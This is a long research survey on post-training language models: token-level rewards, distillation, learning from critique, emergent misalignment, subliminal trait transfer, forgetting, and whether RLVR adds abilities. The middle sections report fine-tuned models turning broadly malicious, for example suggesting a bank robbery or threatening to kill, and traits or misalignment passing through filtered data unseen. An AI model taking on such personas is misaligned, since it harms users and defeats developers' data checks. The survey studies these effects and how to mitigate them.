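Most preference data still consists of judgements of whole answers, and some researchers have tried to derive finer scores from it. An ordinary reward model produces an output at every token, but its training uses only the last one. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested whether the earlier outputs can also identify the better of two answers. Ordinary reward models picked the better answer 84–94% of the time from their outputs at the end, but only 48–60% of the time from their outputs halfway through, compared with 50% for guessing.

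Nikulkov, who works at Meta, added two terms to the training loss. They make the score at each token a prediction of the final score, and discourage jumps between neighbouring tokens. If training succeeds,

score after k tokens ≈ E[final score | prompt and first k tokens]

The change in score from one token to the next then estimates what that token contributed. The largest reward model's accuracy halfway through an answer rose to 88.9%, and its final accuracy stayed the same. In one example, an answer listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered because the later numbers were correct.

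These estimates are still worse than step labels at finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 44.9 out of 100 after learning only from final answers. A model nine times as large that had learned from step labels averaged 78.3, and its size may explain some of the gap.

The new scores also didn't improve the policy. Nikulkov used them in PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. PPO already trains a separate value model to predict the final reward at each token. Using one model for both scoring and prediction cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19% without making the policy worse.

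*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares sentences and tokens as units for assigning reward in RLHF. It uses preference data from HH-RLHF and a reward model trained to score only whole answers. To divide a score among sentences, the method replaces each sentence with alternatives and measures how the score changes, so the reward model always scores a complete answer. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

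At high learning rates, training with token-level shares alone was more likely to become unstable early on, while training with sentence-level shares stayed fairly stable. Chen and colleagues argue that people judge claims and sentences, so a single word's share of their judgement is mostly noise. But at ordinary settings, token-level shares led to a higher final reward than sentence-level ones, and combining the two led to the highest. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the combined method beat sentence-level training 54.5% to 35.4%, with the rest ties. Its lead over token-level training was smaller. Sentence-level shares therefore seem safer, but they don't necessarily produce the best model. Only models judged the results, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference.

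### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation gets feedback on every token from a stronger model, the teacher. The student model first writes an answer. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's answer and computes the probability it would have given each token. The reward for token yₜ is

log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A reinforcement-learning update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive reward and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. If the student and teacher both gave a token a probability of 0.9, its reward is 0. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher only 0.01, its reward is −3.9. The average reward over the student's tokens is −KL(student ‖ teacher). Researchers call this divergence the reverse KL, because ordinary SFT on a teacher's answers minimises the divergence in the other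 direction. Since the student writes the text, it also gets feedback on its own mistakes.

Thinking Machines describes a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is 0, because the ice melts, but the student model treated the question as arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed naturally from the text before it. Grading only the final answer would have marked the solution wrong without showing where it went wrong.

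To measure how much the detail helps, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with RLVR, then distilled the resulting teacher into a student that started as a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final level, and distillation reached that level 7–10 times faster, in fewer than 10 steps. The company estimates that distillation used 50–100 times less compute, because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches. In another run, the company trained the student on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem, and the student still came close to the teacher's AIME 2024 score.

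This is strong evidence that token-level feedback transfers a known behaviour faster than pass/fail rewards can discover it. It doesn't show that distillation can replace reinforcement learning, because the comparison leaves out the 70 steps of reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in such results, because it sells Tinker, the training service it used for its distillation work.

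The Qwen team reported a similar saving for its 8-billion-parameter model in 2025. Thinking Machines gives the figures below. Both methods started from a model trained on a teacher's answers. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
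| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher with a tenth of the GPU hours, but that figure excludes the compute used to produce the teacher. The teacher's greater knowledge may also have raised the score, so the table, unlike the same-model experiment, doesn't isolate the effect of more detailed feedback.

Thinking Machines calls the reverse-KL reward "unhackable" because a high reward always means that the teacher assigns the text a high probability. Using this reward avoids the errors of a separate reward model, but not the teacher's own errors.

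### Written criticism

A developer working on the strongest available model has no stronger model to copy, but written criticism can also provide detailed feedback. A comment such as "Zuma left office in 2018" identifies the false sentence and helps to correct it, and takes much less work to write than a new answer.

Users want a good answer the first time, without having to criticise a draft. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write an answer, read a criticism and try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts often improved the second answer but did little for the first. They therefore trained the model to give the revised answer without seeing the first attempt or the criticism. In a second method, they trained the model to predict the criticism of its own answer.

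The table shows scores for first answers, without any criticism. Automatic checks gave the rewards for the puzzles and maths, and a language model judged the stories.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Learning from revisions | Predicting criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
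| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, and much smaller in maths. Learning from revisions worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with only a statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the criticism mattered as well as the chance to try again.

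But the critic was Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large as the student. Its comments could include knowledge that the student lacked, much as a teacher's probabilities can. The experiment shows that criticism from a strong model is useful, but it doesn't show that criticism from a model no stronger than the student would be.

How the algorithm calculates the update also matters. If the criticism is so good that 95% of revisions are right, all eight revisions in a group will be right 66% of the time. Comparing them with one another then gives no update, even though the model's first answers may still be poor. The team therefore compared each revision with the average reward of the first answers.

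### A model as its own teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, removed the need for a stronger model. In their method, SDPO, a model writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program. The same model then reads the question together with the feedback and recomputes the probability of every token in its original answer. The advantage of a token, which determines how strongly the update pushes it up or down, is

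log p(token | question, feedback, answer so far) − log p(token | question, answer so far)

In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Adding this feedback to the prompt lowered the probability of the tokens that set the end of the range and hardly changed the probability of most others. The feedback didn't contain the corrected code, but it was enough for the model to locate its mistake.

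The team trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with feedback from test cases. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Half of the tests used for the final score were also used in training, so both methods may do worse on new problems.

SDPO uses different feedback from GRPO and assigns a value to each token instead of one to the whole answer. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token values into one value per answer. This version still beat GRPO, so some of the gain came from using the feedback. Giving each token its own value improved the result further, and evaluating the 100 most likely tokens at every position improved it most.

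When a task provided only pass/fail results, SDPO used a successful attempt as feedback for the failed ones in the same group. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO did better on a few tasks. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times and repeated the same calculation, possibly because GRPO rewards every token of a successful answer, including filler.

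SDPO works only if the model can identify its own mistakes. Its advantage over GRPO was large for the bigger Qwen3 models and slight for the smaller ones, and it did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Adding GRPO's pass/fail signal improved the result for the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly worsened it for Qwen3-8B. This is the clearest evidence that the value of finer feedback depends on the grader. The method and the test results were the same, but a weak model's token-level judgements were less useful than a simple pass or fail.

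The teacher is the same model as the student, so it also changes during training. When the team let it change freely, training eventually broke down. Keeping the teacher close to the original model, or updating it slowly, prevented this.

### When a better teacher makes the student worse

A teacher that gives better answers on average than its student can still make the student's answers worse. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this with a choice among three answers. The table uses invented numbers to show one small step of an idealised reverse-KL update, which multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher/student)^0.1 and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

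| Answer | Reward | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 55% | 5% | 8.3% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 1% | 75% | 63.5% |
| Bad | 0 | 44% | 20% | 28.2% |
| Average reward | | 0.555 | 0.425 | 0.400 |

The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the update makes that answer less probable. But the bad answer started out four times as probable as the excellent one, so it gains more of the freed probability. With a fixed teacher and enough training, the student would eventually reach the teacher's average of 0.555. The problem is more serious when training stops early or the teacher keeps changing, as it does in SDPO.

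Agrawal and colleagues also show that grading each token separately can miss the cause of a later mistake. A model might begin its answer about South Africa by promising the exact dates of every presidency, although it doesn't know them well. A teacher may object only to the false dates that follow. The update then corrects the dates without making the promise less likely.

Their method, DistIL, changes both parts of the update. It moves the student's probabilities directly towards the teacher's. In the example, moving a tenth of the way would raise the average reward to 0.438. It also updates each token based partly on where the student and teacher disagree later in the answer. After five hours of training on science questions with automatic checks, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. SDPO was less stable in longer runs, and the share of biology questions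 it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell after about 100 steps.

On LiveCodeBench, where the feedback included error messages, DistIL solved 48.2% of the problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. SDPO was already 6.2 points better than GRPO, and DistIL's more careful credit assignment added only 1.5 more.

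## How far does a small amount of fine-tuning spread, and how long does it last?

Fine-tuning on one task can change a model's behaviour on others, because it alters parameters that the model also uses for those tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an extreme case. They used SFT to train GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

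One explanation for the spread is that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of author and character, because this helps it predict text. For example, a model predicts the second half of a sarcastic forum post better if it has picked up the sarcasm in the first half. Fine-tuning on insecure code can then lower the loss either by teaching the model to write insecure code or by shifting it towards the kind of author who would write it.

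Suppose a model's predictions are a mixture of 99.9% careful author and 0.1% malicious author. The careful author leaves a security hole in 5% of programs and the malicious one in 50%. By Bayes' rule, each program with a hole multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by ten. After three such programs the two authors are about equally likely, and after six the malicious one is 1,000 times as likely. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but giving the malicious author more weight similarly reduces the loss on these programs. Because the two authors also differ on subjects other than code, this could change the model's answers on those subjects too.

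### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had picked after seeing that they gave interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. A control model trained on secure code showed no such misalignment, so training on code alone was not enough to cause it.

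*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with other kinds of bad answers. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. SFT on wrong answers from any of the areas made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but SFT on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

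A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the safety-trained version, so the effect isn't simply a loss of safety training. Fine-tuning on subtly wrong answers also caused slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on absurd ones, and subtle errors are harder to spot when checking a dataset by eye.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using a language model that gave higher rewards to inaccurate answers. A reward carries far less information than a demonstration, yet o3-mini still became misaligned in several areas. The team takes this as a sign that what the model had already learned made malicious behaviour easy to bring out. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or another character instead of ChatGPT.

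### Features for characters

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many features respond to a recognisable theme. The team trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's hidden states as it processed pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Of the 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 whose activity increased most by adding each one to the original model's hidden state.

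Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team then searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

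These experiments are good evidence for the explanation because they change the features directly and measure the effect on behaviour. But the model doesn't seem to adopt a single villainous persona, because the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, and different sets of wrong answers produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

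### How often it happens

Emergent misalignment is much less common in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one version of GPT-4o and of 12 open models on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared the versions on 240 unfinished sentences, with a language model as judge. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat to kill the person after training on insecure code.

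The misalignment appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one of two runs. It also appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of about 40, when its answers were still no worse than those of the model trained on secure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the task performance without a statistically significant rise in misalignment. With medical training data, it was harder to keep the task performance while avoiding the misalignment.

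Other tests raise doubts about the measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that two of eight open models lost around 6 percentage points of capability during the fine-tuning, so part of their apparent misalignment may be due to lost capability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the phenomenon brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length between the datasets. With the lengths matched, the model could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

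The effect therefore occurs in some large models but is not a general consequence of narrow fine-tuning. It also depends on how much of the data is bad. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, before the behavioural test showed any misalignment, so monitoring such features could give an earlier warning.

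Despite these thresholds, a dataset with many errors isn't necessarily dangerous. Only about half of the s1 maths solutions were correct, yet a model still learned to reason from them. Perhaps a failed but honest attempt resembles the work of a careful author, while advice written to mislead doesn't. Nobody has tested this explanation on the s1 data, but it suggests checking what kind of author would write the answers as well as whether they are correct.

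The damage to GPT-4o was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to almost zero, and a similar number of good health answers reduced them to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three mitigations made misalignment less common, but certain triggers, including some harmless prompts, still produced it. A developer who tests only the original questions would miss this remaining misalignment.

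### Traits in data that doesn't mention them

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could find the bad answers in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can also pass through data with no visible trace of it, and called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then used SFT to train a student, a copy of the original model, on the sequences. After training, the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). A misaligned teacher passed on misalignment in the same way, even after they removed numbers with bad associations.

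Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by a small change d. Training the student to match the teacher's predictions about numbers first moves it in the direction Fd, where the matrix F describes how strongly the parameters affect those predictions. The part of this step that points along d is proportional to

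dᵀFd ≥ 0

The student can therefore move towards the teacher or stay where it is, but it can't move away, whatever the text is about. If d also affects the choice of a favourite animal, that choice may change too. The argument holds only for small steps, and it doesn't show how large the effect will be. It also applies only loosely to the owl experiment, where the teacher differed in its prompt, not its parameters.

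Paraphrased text, like numbers, can carry the signal. Gisler and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects. Training another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points. When the original sentences contained insults about dolphins, the preference still rose by 18 points, although separate checks found that nearly all the paraphrases kept the insult. The effect was weaker for eagles, very small for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

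*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. The study used base models with 160 million parameters, trained the students on number sequences with SFT, and compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain among those students |
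|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is far stronger when the models share a base model, though a shared base isn't strictly necessary. Experiments with larger models also found stronger transfer with a shared base. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports weaker transfer between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models than within each of them, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student.

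Even with a shared base model, the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. The effect was strongest with LoRA adapters of medium rank and disappeared when the team trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues found it after training all the parameters of a much smaller model, so it isn't always a side effect of adapters.

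Part of the signal lies in the numbers' overall frequencies. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, and this preserved 40–92% of the transfer in one family of models and 5–36% in another. A statistical test could find a difference in frequencies, but someone reading the sequences would have no reason to connect it with an animal.

Checking the content of model-written data is therefore not enough, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing it often fails to remove the trait. Developers also need to know which model wrote the data and to test that model. The risk is greatest when a model learns from a version of itself. Olmo 3 learned mostly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whose base models differ from its own, so hidden traits should pass to it less easily. *Defence against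 the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes another check for developers who have several datasets from one teacher. The method estimates the change that the datasets all produce in a student, then amplifies it until the student mentions the hidden trait when answering unrelated questions.

### How deep the change goes

A change can spread to many subjects and still mostly affect the start of each answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. If the model opens with a refusal, the rest follows naturally, so training does little to change what would come after a different opening. This leaves the model less protected when an answer begins without a refusal. The finding fits the URIAL comparison, in which base and chat models differed most near the start of an answer.

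The data and its order affect this depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages made the model much more resistant to unsafe text well into an answer. A dataset can look complete but teach little about later words if every refusal in it starts at the first word, so a check should also cover where in the answer the desired behaviour appears.

Depth can also refer to how much of the network changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of post-training. SFT left only 6–15% of the parameters unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning and preference training, including DPO, left 68.5–96% unchanged. The parameters they did change were spread over nearly all layers. Repeating two of the training runs while updating only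 those parameters produced models almost identical to those from the original runs.

The number of parameters that changed depended more on the training data than on the method. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the parameters unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training on text to which the model already assigns high probability requires little change to the parameters.

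Much of the sparsity may come from rounding, though. The models stored their parameters in bfloat16, a format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that is lost. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated such training in a more precise format. The models performed equally well, and the sparsity vanished. Reinforcement learning therefore makes many very small changes, which are not necessarily confined to a small part of the network. The share of unchanged parameters is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, especially since training 13 parameters was enough to improve a model's maths.

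### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training on a new task can also erase older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, either with SFT or with RLVR that rewarded only success. They tested the trained models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained with RLVR kept much more of their earlier ability than those trained with SFT, even without a KL penalty.

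The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the starting model, measured as a KL divergence. This explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small, fully controlled image experiment. The size of the parameter changes predicted forgetting much less well.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers the South African question with "Zuma" 60% of the time, "Ramaphosa" 30% of the time and a full sentence naming Ramaphosa 10% of the time. Keeping only the right answers raises "Ramaphosa" to 75% and the full sentence to 25%. The KL divergence from the starting model is then ln(1/0.4) = 0.92, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. SFT on demonstrations that all use the full sentence would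 lead to a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.3. The SFT model would be no more accurate, but its style would also have changed.

Two further experiments support this account. In the image task, the team calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also trained a language model only on its own fresh, correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, and this caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RLVR. A method that penalised wrong answers but took all its answers from elsewhere caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The advantage therefore comes from training on the model's own current answers, not from penalising wrong ones.

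Developers can therefore choose among equally good answers to a prompt by training on the one to which the model already assigns the highest probability, which should do the least damage to its other abilities. The evidence comes from small models and automatic rewards, and the results may differ with human feedback. RLHF lowered some of InstructGPT's benchmark scores, so on-policy training doesn't prevent forgetting entirely.

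### Learning company documents

Reweighting a model's own answers can't teach it facts it has never seen, such as those in the internal documents on which Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B. The table shows how that training affected the model's IFEval score and how the company tried to limit the damage.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
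| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training Qwen3-8B on the documents alone lowered its instruction-following score by 40 points, although they contained no direction to ignore instructions. The chat data consisted of the model's own answers to prompts from an open dataset, which worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. This fits the finding that a model forgets less when it trains on text like its own. But no mixture of documents and chat data kept the IFEval score at 85%. With LoRA, the model learned less and still forgot.

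In the last step, the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B. None of the prompts were about the documents, but the model's knowledge of them still rose from 36% to 41%. Perhaps the model had stored some facts that it could use only once it was answering questions properly again. The lost behaviour was easy to restore because the company still had a model that behaved that way.

The original model is a convenient teacher, but it is also the kind most likely to pass on hidden traits. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation transferred preferences too, even though the student wrote all the text and the team screened it for the trait. If the original model had a fault, distillation could restore the fault along with the instruction following. Since accurate, harmless documents did so much damage here, checking fine-tuning data has to include testing the trained model on things the data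 never mentions.

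## Can reinforcement learning add abilities that the base model lacks?

Reinforcement learning has taught programs to play Go better than any human without showing them human games. It is less clear whether it can give language models new abilities, because it can reward only answers that a model already produces. Some researchers think it mainly makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already give, an effect they call sharpening. Others report that trained models solve problems their base models couldn't. Nearly all the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mostly in maths, and none of the experiments below used human preferences.

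### The pass@k test

The usual test gives the base model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p = 0.01, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1% with one attempt, 15% with 16 and 72% with 128. Suppose RLVR raises the model's success rate on this problem from 1% to 90%. With one attempt per model, the trained model would seem to have gained an ability, but 128 answers sampled from the base model would probably have included a correct one.

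A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Researchers usually draw n samples per problem, where n is at least k, and count the c right ones. Their estimate is the share of all possible groups of k samples that include a right answer:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Training can raise average pass@k for small k and lower it for large k. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 20% to 95% on one problem and falls from 1% to 0.1% on another. Its average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 47.6%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. The model can still solve the second problem, but needs about ten times as many attempts.

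### Lucky guesses and limits on k

A model can reach the right final answer without solving the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore read the solutions to problems that their models rarely got right. The base model had answered 25 such GSM8K problems correctly, 24 of them at least once with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, where the sample was very small, the count was 5 out of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing therefore explains few of the base model's successes on GSM8K. In coding, a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

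Whether a model can solve a problem also depends on the number of attempts. With an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a proof. But a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so 64 failures don't show that the model can't solve the problem.

The test also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the k samples. A user who asks a maths question usually can't, so making a rare right answer common is valuable even if it doesn't raise pass@256.

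### The case for sharpening

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in maths, coding and visual reasoning. In maths, they chose models whose reinforcement learning had started directly from the base model. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. As one training run progressed, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

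On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The team concludes that the reasoning ability of RLVR models "remains bounded by that of its base model". Less varied output only partly explained the trained model's lower pass@k. When the team raised its sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k rose slightly, but the base model still did better at large k.

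The team also measured the base model's perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, on the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. They found that the solutions resembled those the base model was likely to write. But an average can hide a few very improbable tokens. Suppose the base model gives 960 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9 and the other 40 a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 1.21, against 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. Yet the base model would choose all 40 of those tokens only about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Other wordings may lead to the same answer, so the base model may solve the problem more often than that, but low perplexity doesn't prove that it can do so easily.

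*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 steps of RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do, but the drop in pass@64 is equivalent to one problem in 30, which is weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing its most probable token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. These problems were poor candidates for a new ability, though, because the base model's pass@1 on them was already 23.5% and its pass@4 was 60%. A harder test would use problems that the base model fails hundreds of times in a row.

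In a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the team found that much of the early gain came from formatting. To earn the reward, the model had to mark its final answer in a set way. Before training, it correctly answered 7 to a problem about DVDs but received no reward because it didn't mark the answer. A short period of training raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the team also counted unmarked answers, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

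A prompt with worked examples can also replace some of the training. In another of the team's comparisons, such a prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the prompt raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning. Sharpening is therefore a good explanation for the gain on GSM8K's school problems, but more of the gain on the harder MATH-500 problems remains unexplained.

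*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that even rewards with no useful connection to correctness, such as random ones, could improve some models. A random reward doesn't indicate which answers are right, so the improvement must depend on something the model had already learned. An experiment that reports a higher score after RLVR should therefore include a run with random rewards, to show how much of the gain came from checking the answers.

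### More than favouring the likeliest answer

The trained model can keep its lead as k grows large. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems before and after RLVR, with no SFT in between. They also tested a mixture like the Qwen Pilot Team's, in which the base model took the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

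| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappears only at 256 attempts. The mixture does almost as well as the trained model with one attempt and about 6 points better with 256 (95% interval: 1 to 11 points). The mixture's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance, because the interval just includes zero.

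The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. In 16 solutions to the same problem, the base model used an average of 15.6 different openings, the mixture 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. This suggests that a model can benefit from the better choices it learns in RLVR without losing as much variety. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result doesn't prove the trained model found solutions unavailable to the base model.

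They also tested the simplest form of sharpening, power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results. This favours the answers the model already gives the highest probability, without using a reward. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR reached 84.4%. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, ordinary sampling 10.0% and RLVR 23.1%.

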